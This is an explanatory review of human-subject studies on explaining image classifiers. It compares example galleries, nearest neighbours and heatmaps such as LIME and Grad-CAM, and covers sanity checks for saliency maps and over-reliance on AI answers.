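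People clearly paid attention to the neighbours. The neighbours improved people's predictions more when more of the four belonged to the class the classifier chose, and made predictions worse when few did. The choice of neighbours is therefore very important, and here it was rather rough. Glasgow and colleagues reduced each photograph's 4,096 features to two dimensions and took the closest photographs on the resulting map, without using the part of the classifier that made the final decision.

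The neighbours also changed people's own judgments. In the first block, the group that would later see neighbours recognised whether a photograph was about baseball 98.9% of the time. This fell to 92.4% and 93.4% once the neighbours appeared, while the other group stayed at about 98%. On one photograph, only 56% of the people with neighbours were right, compared with 99% of those without. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had begun to classify the pictures as the machine did. Some may instead have mixed up the two questions, which came one after the other. Under either explanation, anyone who finds a classifier's mistakes by comparing its answers with their own should write down their own answer before looking at the neighbours.

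The neighbours were on the screen during the test, so the experiment measured how much they helped with those particular photographs. A class gallery has to help people predict the classifier's output on images they haven't seen, which is harder. *VisionLogic* (2025), a paper on finding the visual concepts a classifier uses, has a better test for this. Participants first study images together with explanations and the model's predictions, and then predict its output from new images alone. A control group gets no explanations.

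Rong and colleagues came closer to testing a class gallery when they compared I-CEE with Bayesian Teaching. Each of their 100 participants studied 20 example images, with heatmaps and the classifier's predictions, and then predicted the classifier's output on 15 new images from four classes. Each participant did this for both birds and road signs.

On road signs, I-CEE improved predictions by 11.5% (p = 0.007). On birds, people did about equally well with I-CEE and Bayesian Teaching. The researchers point to the six bird photographs that the classifier got wrong, where people predicted its answer correctly 46.3% of the time with I-CEE and 40.3% with Bayesian Teaching. With about 300 answers in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. If the two groups had the same overall score on birds, the I-CEE group must have done about 4 points worse on the nine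 photographs that the classifier got right.

The experiment also didn't test the main idea behind I-CEE, which is to tailor examples to each person. Rong and colleagues chose the images in advance for a simulated user who could tell apart only two of the four classes. They asked participants to study two classes first so that the participants would resemble the simulated user. For road signs, Bayesian Teaching's examples mostly concerned two classes, so I-CEE's examples may have worked better just because they covered all four. Nobody took the test without examples, so we can't tell whether either set was better than nothing.

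### Newer prediction studies

Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. People who tried to work out the predicted class from Borycki and colleagues' part prototypes did only slightly better than chance. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had a more encouraging result with a program that drives a simulated racing car. Like a classifier, the program matches each scene to one of a few options, in this case actions such as accelerating. One group saw prototypes for each action and another saw no explanation, and the test included scenes unlike those the program had trained on. The prototypes helped people anticipate the program's failures but didn't make people more confident overall.

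An algorithm chose these prototypes, and participants rated them about as highly as hand-picked ones for acceleration and slightly lower for the other actions. The ratings measured how well a picture seemed to represent an action, so the hand-picked prototypes wouldn't necessarily have led to better predictions.

The largest of these studies used text. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. The participants learned nothing else about the algorithm. They then saw pairs of new posts and predicted which post the algorithm would rank higher.

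Before running the experiment, the researchers proposed that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets three conditions. People must already be familiar with the concept the algorithm uses, be able to think of that concept as a single idea, and apply it much as the algorithm does. Accuracy was highest when all three conditions held and close to chance when even one failed. The algorithm's complexity mattered much less. For example, people could predict some algorithms built on large language models, but not some that only counted words.

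If this carries over to images, a gallery should work well for a classifier that recognises cows roughly as people do, and badly for one that relies on compression artefacts, however carefully someone chooses the pictures. But the three conditions don't seem to be enough for a gallery to work. "Grass" is a familiar and simple concept that people and classifiers could apply in the same way, yet someone who had seen only twelve cows on grass would probably predict that a grass classifier recognises cows. In a ranked feed, people can compare the posts at the top with those at the bottom, whereas most galleries show only images that the classifier put in the class. Popowski and colleagues' result is therefore another reason to include images that the classifier left out.

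### Judging the output and deciding when to rely on it

In practice, people often have to decide whether to believe a classifier's output. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, tested how this decision depends on knowing the subject. They first showed 96 English speakers a typical image of every digit. Participants then saw a classifier's labels for ordinary handwritten digits and for digits in the Kannada script, with three nearest neighbours for each. They rated how correct each label was from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 4 and 5 as "correct" and 1 and 2 as "wrong".

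| | Ordinary digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels recognised | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong labels recognised | 77% | 43% |

People who don't know a script can see that two characters differ, but they can't tell whether the difference matters. Showing them three neighbours doesn't help much, because these show only a little of the variation within one class and don't show where the next class begins. The same problem could arise with medical images, since many people who need an explanation can't judge the images themselves.

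Ford and Keane conclude that the examples didn't help people find mistakes in the unfamiliar script. They may be right, but their study can't show this because everyone in it saw examples. They also describe earlier experiments by Kenny and colleagues on ordinary digits, in which some people saw no examples. Seeing examples led people to rate the classifier's mistakes as more correct, although they still recognised them as mistakes. Ford and Keane's later method of showing typical images reduced this leniency compared with showing nearest neighbours, but that study also had no group without examples.

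In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) used examples to teach people when to let an AI system answer for them. People answered questions about short passages of text. The AI system was simulated and was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. The researchers assumed that people apply what they learn from an example to similar cases, and searched for the examples that would lead to the fewest bad decisions on that assumption.

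Participants worked through nine of these examples. For each one, they answered a question, saw the correct answer and the system's answer, and looked at two contrasting cases that showed how far the lesson applied. They then wrote the lesson down. Of the 50 people taught this way, 25 wrote accurate lessons, such as that the system was good at questions about a certain topic. In a group whose examples were selected by a different method, 14 of 50 did. People who wrote accurate lessons later scored 62.8 out of 100 on new questions, and the others scored 53.5. Some of that gap may exist because careful people write better lessons and also answer more questions correctly.

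The people who had this training scored 58.2 overall, while a group without training scored 57.6. The trained group did better on the questions they chose to answer themselves (67.6 against 57.6) and worse on those they left to the system (50.7 against 57.8). So they had learned when to rely on themselves but not when to rely on the system. The comparison slightly favors the untrained group, because they could see the system's answer before deciding whether to use it.

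Half the participants missed this simple pattern, which is discouraging. Mozannar and colleagues simulated a model because the mistakes of the real model they first looked at formed only a few small clusters. An image classifier that fails only on distant birds against bright skies would probably be harder to learn about than a system that is always wrong about football.

### Feeling that one understands

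How well people feel they understand a classifier is easier to measure than how well they can predict it, because people can rate the feeling in seconds. *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) collected ratings from 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online game in which a program tries to recognise what people draw. Some users saw other people's drawings of the thing they had tried to draw, while others saw drawings that resembled their own but were of different things.

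When the program failed to recognise a drawing, people who saw examples of what they had tried to draw felt that they understood the program better and thought it was more capable. Their higher opinion of it could be fair if the examples showed them that their own drawing was unusual. Drawings of other things didn't always improve people's opinion of the program, and the researchers suggest that these drawings may have exposed its limitations.

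Choosing explanations by how much people like them may favor less informative ones. If someone draws a pear and the program classifies it as a light bulb, the light bulbs it scored as similar are probably better evidence about its decision rule than pears are, but people may find the pears more satisfying. The study didn't test whether either kind of example helped people predict the program's next classification.

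Other studies also suggest that people's ratings are a poor measure of how well they can predict the classifier. In the baseball experiment, people shown neighbours predicted better but were slightly less confident (4.75 against 4.89 on a seven-point scale). Ford and Keane's participants rated the examples for wrong labels as slightly more helpful with Kannada digits than with ordinary ones (3.71 against 3.49 out of 5), although they caught far fewer of the mistakes with Kannada digits. In Müller and Klausing's railway study, matching distance and direction raised people's ratings more when they agreed with the AI's verdict, so a rating may partly reflect what they think of the answer.

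### How often researchers test explanations on people

Few papers on explainable AI seem to report any test on people. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory found such tests in only 126 of 18,254 papers, according to a news story from the laboratory. The original publication gives the number as 128 (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, in the extended abstracts of CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction). Both figures round to 0.7%.

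The researchers searched the titles and abstracts of 18,254 papers for phrases in which a word such as "human" or "user" comes just before one such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "feedback". They read only the 253 papers that matched. Of these, 128 included a test on people, 109 did not, and 16 were off topic.

The search would have missed many real tests because "user study" wasn't among its phrases. The abstracts of I-CEE (100 participants) and Ford and Keane's 2022 study (96 participants) contain none of the search phrases, so the true share is probably well above 0.7%. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would bring it only to 7%. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five evaluated their method with users. That is probably a better estimate for prominent work, though it still means that most methods weren't tested with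 users.

Many of the existing tests are weak. Among the 128 papers, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Suh and colleagues also saw many evaluations that only asked people whether they found a method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse explanation. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (2025) adds that existing studies are hard to reproduce and rarely involve realistic users or applications. Most of the experiments on example images also lacked realistic users, since they relied on paid online participants who had no use for the classifier outside the study. The QuickDraw players were an exception, because they were already using the program when they saw the examples.

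## How do example images compare with feature attribution?

Heatmaps are the main alternative to example images, and LIME and Grad-CAM are two of the most widely used ways to make them. Much of what people can and can't learn from a heatmap depends on how these two methods work.

### How LIME and Grad-CAM work

LIME needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, describe it as a simple linear approximation of the model in the neighbourhood of the case it explains. For a photograph, LIME works like this:

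1. It divides the photograph into regions of similar colour, such as the cow's body, the grass and the sky.
2. It makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of regions masked in grey.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "cow".
4. It fits the following formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original:

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

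Here zᵢ is 1 if region i is visible and 0 if a mask covers it. The weight wᵢ is roughly how much the probability rises when region i is visible, and the heatmap colours each region by its weight.

A sum like this can't represent every rule. Suppose one classifier outputs "cow" only when it detects both a cow's shape and grass, while another does so when it detects either one. Each is tested on four copies of an image: one with both regions visible, one with only the cow, one with only the grass, and one with neither. If the four copies count equally, the best-fitting weights for both classifiers are 0.5 for the cow and 0.5 for the grass. Giving more weight to the copies nearest the original makes the weights larger for the classifier that needs both regions. But the cow and the grass still get equal weights, so the two heatmaps look the same if each is scaled to its own brightest region.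 The classifiers give different outputs for the copy with only the cow visible, but the heatmap doesn't show the result for any single copy.

Grad-CAM needs access to the inside of the network. The last convolutional layer holds a grid of locations, often only 7 × 7, with an activation for each of many channels. Grad-CAM gives channel k the weight

αₖ = average over the grid of ∂y/∂Aₖ

where y is the score for the class and Aₖ is the channel's activation. The weight is large if a slightly higher activation would raise the score a lot. The value of the heatmap at each location is then

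max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

and Grad-CAM stretches the grid to the size of the photograph.

Suppose one channel responds to cow hide and has a weight of 0.6, and another responds to green and has a weight of 0.4. A location on the cow has activations of 4 and 0, which gives a weighted sum of 2.4. A location on the grass has activations of 0 and 6, which also gives 2.4. The heatmap shows only these sums, so a viewer can see that a location mattered but not whether the cause was hide or green.

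### One cow and one shortcut

A classifier might output "cow" whenever much of the background is green, whether or not the green is grass. It would then label a photograph of a brown cow on grass "cow".

A good heatmap of this photograph would mark the grass and leave the cow almost blank. This is useful because it shows at once that the cow contributes little. But the viewer will probably conclude that the classifier responds to grass, and then wrongly expect it to miss a cow in front of a green barn.

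A gallery for the class might show nine cows on grass, one in front of a green barn, one beside a green lorry and one on artificial turf. A careful viewer could work out that grass isn't necessary and that green is always present. But every photograph contains a cow, so most viewers would think the classifier recognises cows.

Someone with both explanations could learn from the heatmap that the background matters and from the gallery that the backgrounds are all green. They would still need to test an image of a cow on brown earth, because the backgrounds might also share something less obvious, such as brightness. This is a good argument for methods that combine examples with highlighting, and it shows why Mann considered neither plain photographs nor heatmaps sufficient to explain a class.

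### Can people tell whether the classifier is right?

Most direct comparisons of examples and heatmaps ask people whether the classifier's answer is correct. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), tested this with 320 lay people and 11 experts. Each participant saw a photograph, the label that a network called ResNet-34 had given it, and the network's confidence. Some also saw one of the following:

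- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the class's score
- a heatmap from a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture and knows nothing about the classifier
- the three training images of the predicted class that were nearest to the photograph in the network's embedding.

Participants answered 30 test questions about either ImageNet photographs or dog breeds. A third of the photographs had the right label and a third had the wrong one. The rest were adversarial images, which the network also got wrong. The average scores were:

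| | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with neighbours than with Grad-CAM or the prominent-object map. In one case, the network labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet". The neighbours had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, whereas the heatmap only marked the bird.

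On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with neighbours or Extremal Perturbation than with no explanation. All the dog scores are also less impressive than they look. The network was wrong on two-thirds of the images, so always answering "no" would have scored about 67%.

The researchers then left out the adversarial images and weighted the others by how often each kind occurs in practice. This reversed the result for dogs. People shown neighbours scored 82.9%, better than every other group and an automatic rule that accepted any label above a certain confidence, which scored 81.1%. The result probably reversed because explanations made people accept more labels, which helps when the classifier is usually right and hurts when it is usually wrong. An experiment with mostly wrong labels can therefore make an explanation look harmful when it would help in normal use.

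The prominent-object map contained no information about the classifier, yet people did about as well with it as with Grad-CAM. Any help people got from the heatmaps may therefore have come from having the main object pointed out to them.

Before every question, all participants saw a definition of the predicted class and three random training images that the network had correctly and confidently assigned to it. Because every group saw these examples, the experiment measured what a heatmap or neighbours added to them, and was not a clean comparison between heatmaps and examples.

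The experts were machine learning researchers. The six who saw neighbours scored 76.7% (138 of 180 answers correct), and the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps scored 68.0% (102 of 150). Nguyen and colleagues call neighbours significantly more useful to experts, but even if all the answers were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time.

A follow-up with 709 people makes neighbours look less helpful, though it had no heatmap group. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) compared an ordinary network that gave no explanation with classifiers that label an image by a vote among similar training images and show up to five of those images as the explanation. One version also compares patches of the photographs and draws boxes around the five pairs of patches that matter most. Half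 of the labels were wrong.

| | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 81.6% | 65.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 75.8% | 64.8% |
| Neighbours chosen by patches, with boxes | 77.2% | 69.7% |
| Neighbours chosen by patches, boxes hidden | 77.6% | 65.7% |

On ImageNet, people did best with no explanation, the opposite of the 2021 result. But each classifier's users saw different photographs and mistakes, so some groups may have had easier questions. Comparing the same explanations with and without boxes is fairer. The boxes improved accuracy by 4 points on birds and made no significant difference on ImageNet, perhaps because most people already know what everyday objects look like.

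People who saw plain neighbours caught only 33.2% of the wrong bird labels, compared with 41.2% for people who saw no explanation and 53.5% for people who saw boxes. A close neighbour makes a mistake look reasonable, as also happened with Ford and Keane's badly written digits.

### Neighbours from several classes

One remedy is to show neighbours from other classes too, because a photographed bird may look very like a Caspian tern until it is compared with an elegant tern. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced five neighbours from the predicted class with one from each of the classifier's five most probable classes. In a test on 60 people, this raised accuracy at judging bird labels from 54.6% to 64.6%. Both groups saw five images, so the improvement came from the choice of images.

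A gallery could use this idea by placing the class next to the classes the classifier most often confuses it with. But the study had no heatmap group, so it can't show whether neighbours from several classes would work better than a heatmap.

The same researchers also trained a second network to judge whether two photographs show the same species. They multiplied the classifier's probability for each class by the second network's score for the neighbour from that class. This raised accuracy on birds from 85.8% to 88.6% without changing the classifier. The neighbours must therefore have contained evidence about the bird's species that the classifier hadn't fully used. This makes them useful for correcting the classifier, but people who do better with neighbours may have learned about birds rather than about what the classifier does.

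This is the main weakness of all three experiments as evidence about the decision rule. They also used neighbours of a single photograph rather than class galleries.

The results look different when people are asked about the classifier itself. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with barns and flagpoles, heatmaps helped people predict the classifier's mistakes, while examples made no significant difference. In the 2022 study of unknown shortcuts by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, people rated defective classifiers slightly lower than normal ones when they saw heatmaps, but not when they saw influential training images. Even with heatmaps, people didn't do well in either study, and neither study used class galleries. Still, examples seem to have an advantage over heatmaps mainly for checking labels.

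In a 2020 survey by Jeyakumar and colleagues, participants preferred examples to the other explanations for images, audio and sensor data, but preferred LIME's highlighted words for judging the sentiment of a text. As in the QuickDraw study, though, the examples people like may not be the most informative.

### Relying on a wrong answer

An explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong answer they would have rejected on their own, which researchers call over-reliance. Chen, Liao and colleagues studied this with 26 people, using two tasks that didn't involve images. Half the people judged from a table of facts whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the other half guessed someone's profession from a short biography.

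Each person first judged 16 cases alone. They then judged the same cases with the AI's prediction, seeing LIME weights for eight and two nearest neighbours for the other eight. The AI was right on ten of the 16.

| Correct decisions | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| AI with LIME | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| AI with neighbours | 71.1% | 71.2% |

The AI alone would have scored 62.5%, so people shown neighbours did better than either people or the AI alone. The samples were small, and the improvement over working without AI was only borderline significant for income (p = 0.07) and profession (p = 0.04).

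LIME seems to have made people defer to the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. When participants were first right about a profession and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 41% of the time with LIME and 75% with neighbours. When they were first wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer 72% of the time with LIME and 58% with neighbours. While thinking aloud, some participants said LIME's highlighting led them to scan the coloured words instead of reading the biography.

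The comparison wasn't quite even, because each neighbour came with its true label as well as the AI's prediction. People could therefore see whether the AI had been wrong about similar cases, which they couldn't learn from the LIME weights. This seems to have mattered a lot. When people were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 24 cases and switched to the AI's in 14. The AI had been wrong about both neighbours in 13 of those 24 cases, but in only two of those 14.

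A gallery can easily include the same information if the true labels are available. For example, the caption "labelled robin, actually a redstart" under a photograph would warn people about a likely mistake. Results with other kinds of examples may differ. Chen, Liao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin in which example-based explanations did worse than feature-based ones at helping people rely on an AI appropriately.

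### Explaining the difference from an example

*Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, February 2026) combined examples with a kind of feature attribution, also using tabular data. The method imitates estate agents, who value a house by starting from the price of a similar one and adjusting for the differences.

In one illustration, the similar house is worth $600,000. Reducing its living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet subtracts $76,800, improving its condition by one grade adds $2,800, and moving it 0.05 miles closer to the city centre adds $44,800. The result is about $570,700. The adjustments follow the AI model's predictions as closely as possible, so they show how much each difference affects those predictions. The last adjustment looks suspicious because 0.05 miles is only about 80 metres. The explanation is useful because it leads people to question this step, whether the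 fault lies in the model or in the method of adjustment.

The researchers asked 330 people to estimate house prices or salaries. People who saw examples adjusted step by step made smaller errors than people who saw unadjusted examples, and they gave narrower ranges for their estimates. Adjusting each example in a single step with LIME was not significantly better than leaving it unadjusted. Errors were lowest with two or three examples and rose again with four.

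Participants estimated the true price or salary, so this study also didn't test whether they could predict the model's output. The method is also hard to transfer to photographs. A program can change a house's listed attributes one at a time, but changing a robin's breast colour without altering the lighting or texture needs a very good image editor.

### Does the heatmap depend on the classifier?

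Some heatmaps look convincing but barely depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed this with two tests. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checks whether the heatmap changes. The second trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels. This network can memorise the labels but can't learn any real connection between images and classes, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a normal network.

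Grad-CAM passed both tests, as did plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the score is to each pixel. Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, failed. Its heatmaps barely changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained model. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the maps from Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, also failed.

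Other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. In MNIST, the background pixels are zero, so their product is zero whatever the network has learned, and the digit remains visible even in the heatmap of a random network. The signs of the values did change, which a numerical comparison could detect but a person looking at the heatmap might miss. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also points out this mismatch between the measurements and how the heatmap looks.

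The choice of test images matters too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that each contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained a separate network to name each one. Guided Backpropagation now passed, because it marked the right object for each network and gave a visibly different result for a random network. Nearly any reasonable heatmap will mark the object in a single-object picture, so pictures with two objects are probably a better test of whether the heatmap follows the network. The original result still matters, because a user normally can't tell which situation they are in.

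Researchers were still using the random-weights test in 2025, when *Disentangling Visual Transformers* found that its heatmaps changed greatly when the weights were random and took this as a sign that they show what the model sees. The change shows only that the heatmaps depend on the weights, and they could still mark the wrong region.

### Do people understand more with a more accurate heatmap?

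Many researchers score heatmaps automatically, for example by checking how well they overlap with a box a person drew around the object. These scores are a poor measure of how useful a heatmap is. In the experiment by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, none of three such scores had a correlation above 0.22 with people's accuracy.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (March 2026) tested the effect of accuracy more directly in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. They showed 200 people wavy lines and asked them to predict whether a simulated AI would output "A" or "B". Each line contained a peak, which meant A, or a valley, which meant B, among random bumps of similar size. A heatmap marked part of the line. Depending on the group, 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the marked part covered the peak or valley. People practised on 20 lines with feedback and were then tested on 20 more.

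| Share of the heatmap in the right place | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. Predictions were clearly worse at 70% than at 100%, and a further drop to 55% made no meaningful difference. The result for 85% was inconclusive.

Even with a perfect heatmap, only 23 of 51 people got at least 80% right, and many of the others did little better than guessing. The heatmap showed where the deciding feature was but not whether it was a peak or a valley, so people had to work out what to look for. Of the 23 who got at least 80% right, only 12 correctly described the rule afterwards. Nine described a different rule, and two said they had found no pattern. The cow photograph raises the same difficulty, because a perfect heatmap can mark the grass but the viewer still has to guess that its colour matters.

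Every group in the experiment saw a heatmap, so the results can't show whether a badly placed heatmap is worse than none. The experiment also used artificial data to stop people from relying on prior knowledge. With photographs of cows, that knowledge might make the heatmap easier to understand, or it might lead people to the wrong rule sooner.

People's sense that they understood the AI was again a poor guide to how well they could predict it. In the 55% group, 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although on average the group predicted it hardly better than chance.

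### An equivalent check for galleries

Adebayo and colleagues say that their tests apply to any kind of explanation, and Hanawa and colleagues' check on nearest neighbours was a version of the random-weights test. To apply that test to a gallery of nine images chosen from the 960 that a classifier labels "robin", someone would select nine again using an untrained network's embedding and count how many images the two galleries share. Two random selections would share 9 × 9/960 images on average, or about 0.08, so a gallery with an overlap of five or six would clearly fail the test.

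The pool of 960 has to stay the same both times because an untrained network assigns classes almost arbitrarily. If it also determined the pool, the galleries would differ even with a selection rule that ignored the classifier.

For the shuffled-labels test, one would train a network on the same photographs with shuffled labels and make its "robin" gallery from the training images. The network has memorised a random mixture of pictures as robins, so a gallery based on its predictions should be mixed too. If the gallery still shows nine robins, the images were chosen by their true label.

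Passing these tests is only a minimum. A random draw from the images labelled "robin" would pass the shuffled-labels test, but a viewer couldn't tell from it whether the classifier relies on the red breast or the grass. A more demanding test would use two properly trained classifiers that usually agree, one recognising cows by their shape and the other by a green background. People would see a gallery from one classifier and predict its output on cows in the desert and on empty fields. If their predictions were the same whichever gallery they saw, the galleries would have failed to show how the classifiers differ.

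Researchers could also copy the design of Baer and colleagues by deliberately making some galleries less accurate. In a gallery of 20 images, replacing three, six or nine with photographs that the classifier puts in another class would make it 85%, 70% or 55% correct. This would show how many errors a gallery can contain before people's predictions get worse. The experiment should also include a group that sees no gallery, to show whether a perfect gallery helps.

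### Language models as stand-in participants

Tests like these are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to try them on language models first. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (November 2026), Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley repeated versions of five human studies with 14 language models that accept images. They checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. The average agreement was 0.65, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

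One of the five was the income task from Chen and colleagues, which compared LIME weights, neighbours and no AI. All 14 models' rankings correlated positively with the human one, and four matched it exactly, but a random order of three conditions has a 50% chance of correlating positively. Most of the imperfect rankings had a correlation of 0.5, which means that two adjacent conditions were swapped. LIME and no AI were only half a percentage point apart in the human results, so a model that swapped those two may not have been wrong about people.

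The researchers set aside the profession task because the language models were already so accurate without help that explanations could barely improve their answers. The same problem could easily arise with photographs of common animals, which current models recognise very well. The models received the feature attributions as numbers in text, so the researchers didn't test how they respond to a heatmap.

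The researchers recommend using language models to supplement tests on people, particularly for comparing very different kinds of explanation. That seems sensible for galleries too. A language model could help someone discard the weakest of ten gallery designs before recruiting participants. It would be much less reliable for measuring belief projection, because its predictions about how a classifier recognizes a barn may differ from a person's.
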